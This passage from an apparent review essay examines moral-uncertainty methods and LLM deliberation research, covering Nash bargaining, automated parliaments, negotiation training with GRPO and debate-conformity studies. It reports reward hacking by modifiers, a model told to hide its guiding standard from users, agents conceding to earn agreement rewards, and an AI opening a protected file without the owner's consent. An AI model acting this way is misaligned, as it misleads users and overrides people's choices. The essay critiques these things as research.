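The outcome depends heavily on the disagreement point, and no fact about Ana settles what that point is. If the fallback is instead an anonymous note to her friend, worth 4 to honesty and 0 to kindness, option A gains 6 for honesty and 1 for kindness, while B gains 1 and 5. C drops out because honesty would do better with the note. With equal credences, the product of the gains is 6 for A and 5 for B, so changing only the fallback leads Ana to tell her friend tonight.

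An extreme fallback can bring fanaticism back. If failure to agree were worth −1,000 to honesty and 0.9 to kindness, the product would pick silence even though Ana was 99% confident in honesty. Honesty's delegate would lose so much from a breakdown that its bargaining position would be weak despite its 99% share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore describe the method as somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, but not immune.

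They consider several candidates for the disagreement point. One gives each theory its worst result among the available options. Another is a lottery in which each theory dictates the decision with probability equal to its credence. A third is an externally given default, such as doing nothing. They find none of these uniquely compelling.

Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more principled answer for decisions about money. They give each theory's representative a share of the budget equal to the donor's credence in that theory, and the disagreement point is that each representative spends its own share. Suppose a donor has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours funding a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which holds that having children is wrong and favours funding contraception. If each representative spends its half on its theory's favourite cause, the effects cancel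 out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on those. If no such deal is available, the donor splits the money in proportion to credence, as many philanthropists already do. This answer fits Ana's case less well because her decision involves nothing she can divide.

Lotteries raise another problem. A coin toss between telling tonight and staying silent gives honesty 5.5 on average and kindness 5, so it is at least as good as B for both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula allows lotteries, and with equal credences it selects a nearly fair coin toss for Ana, which few people would call a compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise the same objection with a donor who is drawn to splitting his money between poverty and animal welfare. The formula rates the split and a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum as equally good,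 but they doubt that people who want to split would see it that way.

The result also depends on whether questions are settled together or separately. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. One of her theories gives most weight to the question about money, and the other to the question about killing. If she bargains over both questions together, she follows each theory on the question it weighs most heavily, and each scores 9 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she takes the questions one at a time, the formula has her toss a coin for each, and both theories score 0 on average. Newberry and Ord's parliament has the same problem. Bargaining over all of life's decisions at once would avoid it, but nobody could carry out the calculation.

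In a 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a form of expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. This form puts the theories on a common scale by equalising the spread of their scores. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two approaches is better. Bargaining is attractive mainly because it needs no common scale, but it needs a disagreement point, the outcome if the delegates fail to agree, which can be just as arbitrary.

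### Automated Parliaments

Newberry and Ord's delegates are imaginary. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose replacing them with AI models in a design called the Automated Parliament. They hope it could check the moral soundness of another AI's output faster and more cheaply than a panel of people, and so restrain that AI if it began to seek power.

Each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes answers that fit the delegate's theory, a modifier rewrites other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers. Suppose the question is whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and the delegates represent utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duties) and virtue ethics. Each generator writes an answer, which then passes through the other two delegates' modifiers in turn. Each modifier adjusts the answer towards its own theory while trying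 to keep it acceptable to the other delegates. Every evaluator then scores every revised answer from 0 to 1. For each answer, the program multiplies each evaluator's score by the credence in that evaluator's theory and adds up the results. It selects the answer with the highest total.

Ouwerx and colleagues would train the modifiers by reinforcement learning. A modifier earns reward when its version fits its own theory and when that version scores well with everyone. It also earns a bonus for the top-scoring version, but only if that version fits its own theory well enough. Without that condition, a modifier could win by abandoning its theory and becoming a "people pleaser". A modifier might also cheat by declaring the previous answer immoral and adding its own.

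The delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome, but the actual last step is a weighted sum. Newberry and Ord classify a vote of this kind, in which honest voters score each option and the highest total wins, as a form of expected choiceworthiness. Bargaining therefore happens only during the rewriting. The scale from 0 to 1 guards against fanaticism, since no evaluator can give an answer more than 1. Real language models are also harder to deceive about the voting rule than imaginary delegates, because the trick may appear in their training data.

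Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They wrote 60 questions with answers and scored each answer under each of three theories. They gave 40 of the scored questions as examples to the then-current versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT, then asked the models to score the answers to the other 20 under each theory. For comparison, they asked the same models for a single moral score per answer, without examples. They measured error as the sum of the squared differences from the human scores.

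| Model | Error with one score | Error with three scores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.60 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

The average reduction is 57.3%, but the comparison favored the three-score models. A single score can't match three different targets, and even the best possible single scores would have produced an error of about 2.8 on these 20 answers. The three-score models had also seen 40 examples, while the others had seen none. The test shows that a model can learn to imitate its designers' scores for a theory. It didn't involve negotiation, so it isn't evidence that AI delegates would find good compromises.

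### Who sits in the parliament, and do they represent their theories?

Ana can fill her parliament by consulting her own credences, but an AI that serves millions of people has no such starting point. Ouwerx and colleagues suggest adapting the delegates and their weights to the setting and say that finding suitable ones needs more research. The choice of delegates matters most for the theories left out, because a theory without a delegate has no influence. Splitting a theory into copies does not give it more influence under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, where ten identical copies of utilitarianism with 9% each count as much as one version with 90%.

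A prompted model may also misrepresent its theory. In the human scores for the test, a refusal to take organs from prisoners without their consent gets 0 for utilitarianism, meaning it is completely at odds with the theory. Many utilitarians would reply that a practice of harvesting prisoners' organs would spread fear and invite abuse, and that these consequences count. A delegate that learned from such scores would argue for a caricature of utilitarianism. The scores are also somewhat inconsistent. Two of the 40 examples say in almost the same words that promises should be kept even if something more important comes up, yet one gets 0.8 for virtue ethics and the other 0.6. A model may also fail to stay in its role, as many agents with assigned value profiles do.

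However, such faults are easier to find in a parliament than in a single model. Each delegate's scores are separate, so utilitarians could examine the utilitarian delegate and correct it. Ouwerx and colleagues suggest further training on human feedback as one way to improve evaluators. Such corrections would not remove faults shared by all the delegates, which may run on one underlying model, as the agents in Sandbox do.

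### Spending effort where the stakes are high

The parties in a parliament of theories are views that one person finds plausible, whereas contractualism applies the idea of a bargain to people. It holds, roughly, that the right arrangement is the one everybody affected would agree to under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems aim for such agreements. Since a full negotiation usually takes too much time and too many resources, the AI should approximate its result and put in more effort when more is at stake.

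Levine and colleagues rank the possible methods by how much effort they take. The most demanding is for the people affected to negotiate in person, as in a citizens' assembly. A less demanding method is for the AI to simulate what they would agree to. The least demanding is for the AI to apply a rule, such as a ban on touching other people's property, that stands in for earlier bargains. If circumstances change and the rule stops making sense, the AI can return to a more demanding method to work out a new one.

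As one way to make this precise, they define the mutual benefit of an arrangement as the Nash product of everyone's gains, without credences as exponents. The AI then chooses the method that maximises

expected mutual benefit − cost of the method

A simulated negotiation is worth running if what it reveals about people's interests is likely to improve the outcome by more than a penalty for the computation used. Subtracting this penalty makes the decision to negotiate sensitive to exaggeration. If one party overstates its gains tenfold, the product of the parties' gains still ranks outcomes in the same order, but the benefit of negotiating grows tenfold while the penalty stays the same. Exaggeration would not win that party a better deal from any particular method, but it could trigger a longer deliberation.

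Levine and colleagues tested whether prompts can produce this trade-off. They used 240 stories about AI agents that must decide whether to break a rule, for example by opening a protected file whose owner, a research collaborator, can't be contacted. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule does little harm and benefits everyone, while in the 120 easy cases it does more harm and benefits only the rule-breaker. Four models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) responded under four different prompts. One asked for only a yes or no, another told the model to apply simple rules, and a third told it to simulate a negotiation. The fourth told the model to negotiate only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise to follow a rule.

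All four prompts were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, rule-following used few tokens but was often wrong, while simulated bargaining was almost always right but used the most tokens. The selective prompt fell between them in both accuracy and token use, and its benefit was clearest for o4-mini, the smallest model. The yes-or-no prompt also did reasonably well with very little computation, though it did notably worse on the hard cases.

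These results are weak evidence of moral accuracy. Levine and colleagues defined the correct answers by mutual benefit, so the right answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. In the bargaining prompt, they told the model to maximise mutual benefit and ignore other notions of morality, so a model that followed the prompt would score well by definition. The experiment does show that a short prompt can get a model to save its effort for the cases that need it, which is the practical half of the proposal.

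### Do people judge compromises by the product?

If an AI is to approximate agreements that people would accept, it matters whether the Nash product matches their idea of a fair compromise. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested this by asking participants in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three proposals from a health department, each affecting three equally large groups. One proposal, for instance, would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has a larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has a much larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

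Where the two rules disagreed, participants clearly favoured the product. Among those who saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the product, 37 matched the sum, and 63 matched neither. Among those who also saw charts, between 145 and 165 of 216 answers in each condition matched the product. One chart showed each proposal as an area, with the largest area representing the largest sum, and even this strengthened the preference for the product. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that looks only at the worst-off group, and to versions of the sum that penalised inequality.

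The answers without charts are less reliable. When both rules supported the same proposal, only 56 of those 132 answers picked it, not far above the third that guessing would produce. The wording may also have favored the product, since "compromise" suggests that everybody should get something. A question about the best use of public money might have drawn more votes for the sum. Because the groups were equally large, the study also didn't test the exponents, which decide between A and B in Ana's case. The study supports the product as a description of what many Americans mean by a compromise, but it doesn't address whether a compromise is the right response to moral uncertainty.

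### Simulated agreement and actual consent

Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 pm. On New Year's Eve, all the neighbours are invited to a party and agree that it can go on late. An AI that knew this could use their actual consent to justify an exception to the ban. In the story of the protected file, by contrast, nobody has asked the owner. The model works out that he would say yes, because opening the file would benefit him too.

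If the simulated owner agrees, that is evidence about the real owner's interests as the model understands them. Asking the real owner for consent also lets him mention something the model doesn't know, perhaps that the file contains his medical records, and refuse without giving a good reason. The simulation rules out that kind of refusal by design, because the prompt describes the parties as rational actors trying to maximise mutual benefit.

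The case for acting anyway is that if nobody can reach the owner and the delay would hurt everyone, including him, following the rule imposes a loss he would probably not have chosen. Doctors treat unconscious patients on similar grounds. The argument is good when the harm is small and reversible, as in most of the hard cases, and the AI tells the owner afterwards. It is much weaker when the AI could have asked first. Levine and colleagues accept that real negotiation becomes crucial in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement, but they leave open how an AI should recognise such situations.

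The objection has less force against Ana's parliament, because nobody wrongs a moral theory by outvoting it and Ana can ignore the result. But Ouwerx and colleagues also imagine parliaments whose delegates represent a company's customers or the countries negotiating a treaty. Those delegates would make concessions on behalf of people who never appointed them.

Levine and colleagues suggest having people review the simulated bargains. AI debaters would negotiate on behalf of the stakeholders, a human committee would accept or reject each bargain, and developers would train a model on the accepted ones. The committee can judge whether a bargain looks fair, but the stakeholders would also need to see the negotiation before it became training data, because only they can say whether the debaters described their interests correctly.

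## Two copies of a model trained to negotiate a dilemma

Levine and colleagues wanted people to approve each simulated bargain before a model learned from it. *Learning to Negotiate*, published by Anantaprayoon and colleagues in March 2026, does without human approval. Two copies of a language model argue about a dilemma from opposed positions, two judge models score the result, and the score is used to train the model to negotiate better. This differs from Stable Alignment, which used the finished records of a discussion to train a model that had not taken part in it.

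### From a dilemma to a score

Anantaprayoon and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,100 dilemmas. About 30% concern high-stakes professional decisions, such as hospital triage, 40% concern personal relationships, and 30% concern small matters, such as tipping. Ana's question about her friend's unfaithful partner would fit the second group.

Each negotiation also uses one of 25 pairs of opposed personas. A persona is a single hidden priority that the agent must put above the user's request. In one pair, the first agent must share every detail with everyone concerned, and the second must reveal information only to those who need it. Those two would have reason to disagree about Ana's case. Many of the other pairs have little to do with morals, such as a formal business memo against a casual conversation, or beauty against function. Agents with those priorities could agree about Ana's friend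 from the start.

Both agents run on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One copy learns while the other is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed. They exchange messages for up to seven turns. A judge model reads the latest exchange and decides whether both agents have accepted the same concrete plan. Its instructions exclude vague agreement on principles, agreeing to disagree, and one side giving in unwillingly, but they allow details to remain open. Once the judge finds agreement, the model writes up the plan as a final answer, and a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores that answer from 0 to 5. If the agents never agree, the reward is 0.

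### Collective Agency as a moral standard

The score measures an aim called Collective Agency. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, define it as the "infinite expansion of agency across spacetime". They took the idea from a self-published book by Jad Tarifi, one of the co-authors, who had called it freedom. It has four parts:

- knowledge, the expansion of perception and understanding
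- benevolence, the commitment to empower others
- power, the capacity to carry out intentions
- vitality, the ability to renew, grow and endure

The judge gives all four a single score because each is supposed to depend on the others. According to its instructions, power without benevolence is tyranny, and benevolence is ineffectual without power.

Most people value all four, but that doesn't make the growth of agency the right measure for every moral question. Keeping a promise to someone who has died may give nobody more capacity to act, yet many people still think they should keep it. A utilitarian would say that agency matters only because it tends to make lives better. A moral parliament would include delegates for these views, but here only one theory is represented.

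The scoring rules also describe Collective Agency as "not about compromise (where everyone loses a little)" but about synthesis, in which everyone gains. An answer can score 5 only if it weakens no part, and it scores 2 if it advances one part at the expense of another. But a case is usually a dilemma because something of value will be lost whatever one does. Nash bargaining gave Ana the option of a week's grace for the partner, which satisfied honesty and kindness about halfway each. That option would probably score poorly under these rules. Training on such scores gives a model an incentive to present answers in which nobody loses, even where no such answer exists.

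In the 2025 paper, Anantaprayoon and colleagues concede that the aim is abstract and that they still need to check its effect on honesty and harmlessness. They also told the model not to mention Collective Agency in its answers, in case this confused the user, so a user who disagreed with the standard would have trouble noticing that the model was using it.

### How the score changes the model

The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for a model that solves mathematical problems. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

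A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In an invented example, the agents negotiate one dilemma four times and receive the rewards below, which have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.87.

| Dialogue | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
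|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Third (no agreement) | 0 | −3 | −1.60 |
| Fourth | 5 | 2 | 1.07 |

The model learns to negotiate more like it did in the fourth dialogue and much less like it did in the third. The second dialogue has no effect because its score of 3 is the group's average. In a group of stronger dialogues, the same score would be below average, and the model would learn to negotiate less like that.

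Although the judge scores only the final answer, Anantaprayoon and colleagues apply the update to the dialogue that led to it. They want to improve the bargaining, and a model trained on the final answer might only learn to make any plan sound good. However, the training signal doesn't distinguish good messages from bad ones in the same dialogue. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which applies GRPO to another kind of conversation, points out that a useful question and a redundant one in the same dialogue get the same advantage. Likewise, an agent that gives up an important objection in its first message and makes a good suggestion in its second gets equal credit for both.

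If every dialogue in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that dilemma. This happened to about a quarter of the training samples.

### What rewarding agreement does

Dialogues that end without agreement score 0, the lowest score on the scale. The rules otherwise reserve 0 for answers that promote domination, exclusion or the destruction of future agency, so two agents who honestly report that they can't agree score the same as two who agree on tyranny. A coercive plan scores higher, at 1. If three dialogues fail and the fourth ends in such a plan, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the coercive plan gets an advantage of 1.73, which is larger than the advantage the excellent fourth dialogue received in the table.

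That case is extreme, and in the evaluation data no agreed plan scored below 2. Failures were also rare, at about 3% of the training samples, but their average advantage was −1.69. Over 1,900 training steps, this pressure raised the agreement rate on test dilemmas from about 91% to 97% and reduced the average number of rounds needed from 2.3 to 1.9.

Some of the improvement in Collective Agency also comes from having fewer failures. The average score on the test dilemmas rose from about 3.6 to 4.7. These averages appear to count failures as zeros, because the lowest score in each group averaged only 1.6 at the start, less than any agreed plan received. If so, the average for agreed plans alone rose from about 4.0 to 4.8, and the drop in failures accounts for roughly a quarter of the overall gain.

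Anantaprayoon and colleagues worry that faster agreement may be premature compromise, and their results give some support to this. A version of the model that had trained alone also agreed faster than the original model (1.73 rounds against 2.13 in one of two test settings), but a judge preferred the original's resolutions about 60% of the time.

Language models may need little encouragement to agree. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that leading models routinely abandon a contested position after limited resistance. They trained a small model to bargain for a client and rewarded it according to how good the deal was for that client. In their calendar game, a meeting in the client's worst available slot earns 0, the same as no meeting. The reward in *Learning to Negotiate*, by contrast, has no separate term for how well a plan serves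 the agent's own persona. An agent that gives up its priority loses nothing as long as the final answer scores well, so the task is closer to joint problem-solving than to bargaining.

Agreement rates also depend on the debate protocol. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing different stakeholders in an ethical question reached full consensus in only 6% of debates when they had to choose from a fixed list of actions. Changes to the protocol, including a moderator that combined their proposals, brought them close to universal consensus. An agreement rate of 97% is therefore weak evidence of how hard the disagreement was.

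### Results against two rivals

Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared the negotiating model with the original Qwen3-14B and with a copy trained on its own with their 2025 method. GPT-5.2 chose the better of two answers, once by how well it resolved the conflict and once by Collective Agency. Each pair was presented in both orders, and only consistent choices counted. Each cell gives the first-named model's win rate in per cent, first when the model always chose the most probable next token and then with some randomness.

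| Comparison | Conflict resolution | Collective Agency, conflict questions | Collective Agency, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating model against original | 57.1 / 63.0 | 59.4 / 62.2 | 51.8 / 63.4 |
| Negotiating model against model trained alone | 67.7 / 72.8 | 49.1 / 51.4 | 38.4 / 40.4 |
| Model trained alone against original | 39.8 / 41.8 | 62.6 / 58.0 | 68.9 / 68.7 |

Negotiation training made the model better at resolving conflicts, according to the judge, and barely changed its scores on tests of following instructions, science and mathematics. The 57.1% figure is weak evidence because its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost ten points. The 63.0% figure is stronger evidence because its standard deviation was under three points.

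The negotiating model's largest margins are over the model trained alone, but their training also differed in tasks and scoring. The model trained alone was trained on open-ended planning tasks, such as organising a seven-day family trip, and scored its own answers. The negotiating model was trained on dilemmas, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Each model did better on the kind of question it was trained on, as one would expect even if the dialogue had contributed nothing.

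Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. The most useful one would train a single copy on the same dilemmas with the same judge and no partner. In a comparable test in Sandbox, one agent alone produced most of the gain on the standard questions.

There was no human evaluation, so the results depend on how reliable the model judges are. Anantaprayoon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rescore 100 dialogues that GPT-4o-mini had already scored. The two models gave the same score in only 28% of cases, and the correlation between their scores was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. On a second run, GPT-5.2 repeated its own score 91% of the time. Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that only the ranking matters for GRPO, and that GPT-5.2's average rises with GPT-4o-mini's score. But GPT-5.2's average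 was 3.42 for the dialogues that GPT-4o-mini scored 4 and 3.58 for those it scored 5, which is almost no difference.

GRPO can turn such a small difference into a large update. In a group with rewards of 5, 5, 5 and 4, the last dialogue gets an advantage of −1.73, about the same as a typical failure to agree gets. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) dropped the division by the standard deviation from their training method because dividing favours prompts whose scores barely differ.

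### The therapist's dilemma

A client tells a therapist about a serious crime from years ago, for which another person is in prison. Reporting it would breach confidentiality and destroy the therapist's career, while silence would leave an innocent person in jail. One agent has the persona of someone who honours confidentiality, and the other of someone who pursues justice for the innocent. These personas suit the case much better than the 25 training pairs would.

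The first agent opens by saying that its persona compels it to protect the client's trust, but that Collective Agency, the value both agents share, also requires helping the prisoner. This concedes half the argument in the first message, which also suggests looking into anonymous reporting. The second agent proposes that the therapist guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, as an act of restitution. The first calls this a powerful synthesis, and the remaining messages add supporting details.

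The final answer is to guide the client towards voluntary disclosure. According to the answer, this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated" while preserving the therapeutic relationship and the therapist's integrity.

This is good advice as a first step, and an experienced therapist might well begin the same way. It also leaves the decision to the client, which anonymous reporting would not. But the agents avoid the conflict by assuming that the client will agree to confess. If the client refuses, an innocent person remains in jail and the therapist still has no guidance on whether to break confidentiality.

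The judge preferred the negotiated answer to the original model's, which suggested disclosure through a legal intermediary, partly because the original promised too much by "ensuring" exoneration and left too much to the client. The judge missed that the negotiated answer makes the same promise and also leaves the decisive step to the client. The negotiated answer's real advantage is that an open confession is more useful to a court than the anonymous process the original suggested. The judge also gave this reason, so its preference was reasonable even though part of its argument was unsound.

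### Two agents from one model

As in Sandbox, the agents share one model's blind spots, so if neither thinks of the uncooperative client, he won't come up in the negotiation. The personas, which are meant to supply the missing variety, seem to constrain the agents only weakly. An agent told always to question the premises of a request and one told to follow it to the letter agreed in 98.4% of cases, although their instructions should make them clash constantly. They also had the highest average score of any pair. Even the hardest pair to reconcile, order and randomness, agreed 82.5% of the time.

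In *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), a study of policy debates, using a different language model for each value perspective significantly reduced artificial consensus. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also suggest that future work mix models and include more than two parties.

Training with a frozen partner also risks teaching a model how to deal with that particular partner, as happened in *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues trained a model with nine billion parameters to divide books, hats and balls with a fixed copy of the model it started from. The pair agreed 89.7% of the time, but the trained model's agreement rate fell to 59.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, and to 56.3% with another copy of the trained model. When they trained both sides together, each with its own reward, the two resulting negotiators reached agreement with DeepSeek 98.4%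 and 92.7% of the time. Moral negotiation with a shared aim may suffer less from this problem than a game in which the sides compete for items, but *Learning to Negotiate* reports no test with a partner from another model family.

### Training on conflicts that cannot dissolve

Later work on value conflicts has mostly dropped the dialogue between agents. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) treats competing training objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the negotiating parties, so the bargaining takes place inside the training algorithm. In *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026), Reddy and Liu have a single model reason in writing about the conflict.

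De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also trained a single model, but they screened out dilemmas with an escape route like the one in the therapist example. They translated dilemmas from classic novels into logical statements, one for the situation and one for each of two duties. A program then checked that either duty could be fulfilled alone but that no course of action would fulfil both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The therapist's case would fail this check unless its description ruled out a voluntary confession.

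The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical theory, compared them in pairs, and trained on its own preferences. Training made it more decisive. On ambiguous moral questions, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3% before training. But it was about as likely to side with whoever told the story as before, and its accuracy in matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Removing easy compromises was not enough to improve its judgement when the reward still came from a model's comparisons of the arguments.

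Another remedy is to stop treating disagreement as failure. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a design in which a deliberation may end in either a shared position or an explicit account of what the agents still dispute. Anantaprayoon and colleagues could build this into their reward. If a clear account of the disagreement earned a 3, the third dialogue in the first table would have an advantage of −0.90 instead of −1.60 and would rank level with a mediocre agreement. The model might then learn to give up too early, so the judge would need some cases known to have no compromise, such as dilemmas that have passed the logical check.

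## Three models debating a thousand everyday disputes

Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in everyday disputes, and recorded which models changed their verdicts. The negotiators in *Learning to Negotiate* were two copies of one model and were rewarded only if they agreed, but these three models were not trained or rewarded for their debates. The study has appeared under several titles, including *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025) and, in a workshop version, *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*. It covers more than 30,000 debates, including extra runs with open models from DeepSeek and Meta.

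### The disputes and the two protocols

The disputes come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they behaved badly. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272 posts from the first three months of 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. They sorted up to 100 comments on each post by verdict and kept the 1,000 posts on which the commenters disagreed most, so any consensus among the models is about cases that divided human readers.

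The community uses five verdicts: the poster is to blame, only the other party is, both are, nobody is, or the post leaves out something essential. These verdicts don't record which moral theory the judge follows, so they can't reveal, for instance, a shift towards utilitarian reasoning. Each model was asked for one verdict and at most two paragraphs of explanation, and told that finding the correct verdict mattered more than agreeing.

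Suppose Ana has told her friend about the unfaithful partner and asks Reddit whether she was wrong. In the simultaneous protocol, GPT and Gemini each judge her post without seeing the other's answer. The debate ends if their verdicts match. Otherwise, each reads the other's verdict and explanation, and both answer again at the same time. In the turn-taking protocol, GPT answers first and Gemini reads that answer before giving its own verdict, so the transcript never shows what Gemini would have said alone. Both protocols stop after at most four rounds.

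### Who changed their verdict

The table gives the results of the simultaneous debates. The chance column, calculated from the models' first-round verdicts, shows how often two models would agree if each kept its overall mix of verdicts but assigned them to disputes at random.

| Pair | Agreed in round one | Expected by chance | Never agreed | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 47% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
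| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 36% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 45% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

Much of the early agreement reflects the models' shared tendency to blame only the other party, not the poster. GPT did so in 79% to 85% of disputes, and Claude and Gemini in more than half, so their verdicts would often have matched by chance. GPT and Gemini agreed only about eight percentage points more often than expected by chance.

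Agreement after round one came mostly from one model adopting the other's verdict. GPT and Gemini reached consensus after round one in 290 disputes, but GPT changed its verdict in only six, so the joint verdict matched GPT's original one in at least 284. GPT's original verdict also became the joint one in at least 214 of the 245 disputes that it and Claude settled late. When the two sides disagreed, Gemini most often switched from blaming the poster to clearing them. Claude typically made a smaller change, from blaming both parties to blaming only the other one. For someone like Ana, adding GPT to the panel would have made a favourable verdict more likely, whatever the merits of her case.

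Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of its debates with GPT, but in at least 122 of those the two models never reached the same verdict.

Gemini's verdicts also changed with the instructions, even before it had seen another model's answer. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked it to judge the posts alone, it cleared the poster in about 27% of disputes and blamed both sides in about 25%. In the first round of a debate, the figures were about 51% and 7%. GPT and Claude gave roughly the same mix of verdicts in both settings. The two prompts differ in wording and output format, so the prospect of a debate may not have caused the shift. Still, Gemini's opening verdict in a debate is a poor guide to what it would tell a user who asked it directly.

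### Inertia and conformity as numbers

Sachdeva and van Nuenen combined all these debates in one statistical model, which gives each of the five verdicts a score. For model m, judging dilemma d, the score of verdict v is

score(v) = θ_mv + φ_dv + α_m·s + γ_prev,m·n_prev + γ_within,m·n_within

The first term, θ_mv, is the model's baseline preference for that verdict. The second, φ_dv, is the dilemma's own effect on the score, which is the same for every model. In the third term, s is 1 if the model gave this verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α_m measures inertia. The last two terms measure conformity, based on how often the verdict came up in earlier rounds (n_prev) and how many agents have already given it in the current round (n_within). When the agents answer simultaneously, n_within is always zero. The probability of a verdict is e raised to the power of its score, divided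 by the sum of these exponentials for all five verdicts.

The estimates are easiest to read as multipliers on the odds of choosing a verdict.

| Model | Gave it in the previous round | Each mention in earlier rounds | Each mention in the current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

Suppose a model would otherwise be equally likely to clear Ana or to blame both sides, but the agent before it has just blamed both sides. If those are the only two possible verdicts, GPT would follow the earlier speaker with a probability of 90%, Gemini with 84% and Claude with 51%. If the model had cleared Ana in the previous round, inertia would work against conformity, and these probabilities would fall to 51% for GPT, 65% for Gemini and 19% for Claude, ignoring the small effect of earlier rounds.

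GPT is thus both the most inert and the most conformist of the three models. In simultaneous debates, it gives its first verdict before seeing the others', and only the weak influence of earlier rounds counteracts its inertia. In turn-taking debates, it may see another agent's verdict before giving its own.

The formula uses only the verdicts, not the explanations. If GPT adopted Claude's verdict because Claude's explanation mentioned an important detail in the post, the estimate of conformity would rise as much as if GPT had copied the verdict without considering the explanation. Inertia is equally ambiguous, since a model may repeat its verdict because its reasons were good.

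Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that some inertia has nothing to do with reasons. They gave models 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale, then presented each dilemma again with a note falsely saying that the model had previously chosen an answer it did not favour. GPT-4o then preferred the planted answer to its real one in 90% of trials, but in only 17% when the note attributed the planted answer to another AI. Newer models switched to the planted answer less often, in 12% of trials for GPT-5.4, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max. The Reddit study used older models than these, so its estimates of inertia may be too high for current systems.

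Conformity may also take a different form in larger groups. In another experiment, Wang and Koch had a model state its view and then read arguments from three copies of itself, each assigned to support or oppose that view. The two less capable models lost confidence steadily with each additional opponent. The five more capable models held their position against two opponents and one ally, and three of them were more confident then than when all three copies supported them. When all three copies opposed them, the more capable models abandoned their position in 41.5% of trials and the less capable models in 91.5%. The formula for the Reddit debates adds the same amount for every extra vote, which is reasonable with two or three agents but would miss a threshold like this.

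### The same pair in a different order

When Claude and GPT answered simultaneously, they agreed in 66% of disputes. When GPT answered after Claude, they agreed in round one in nearly 90% of disputes, but when Claude answered after GPT, they did so in only about 40%. Answering second therefore made GPT more likely to agree with Claude and Claude less likely to agree with GPT.

This comparison is good evidence that GPT was not simply persuaded. In the simultaneous debates, GPT read Claude's explanation in every dispute where they disagreed, but changed its verdict in only about 9% of them. When GPT went second, roughly 70% of the disagreements disappeared. Claude's opening arguments should have been about equally good in both settings. The main difference was whether GPT had already given a verdict, so the timing of the arguments mattered more than their content. One could still argue that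 GPT weighed the arguments properly when it read them before giving a verdict, and that its mistake was refusing to change its verdict in the simultaneous debates.

Gemini also tended to follow the first speaker. When it went second, about 90% of its debates ended in the first round, whether Claude or GPT had spoken first. Debates among all three models almost always reached consensus, but the verdict depended on the speaking order. When GPT spoke first and Claude third, the group cleared the poster in over 70% of disputes, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

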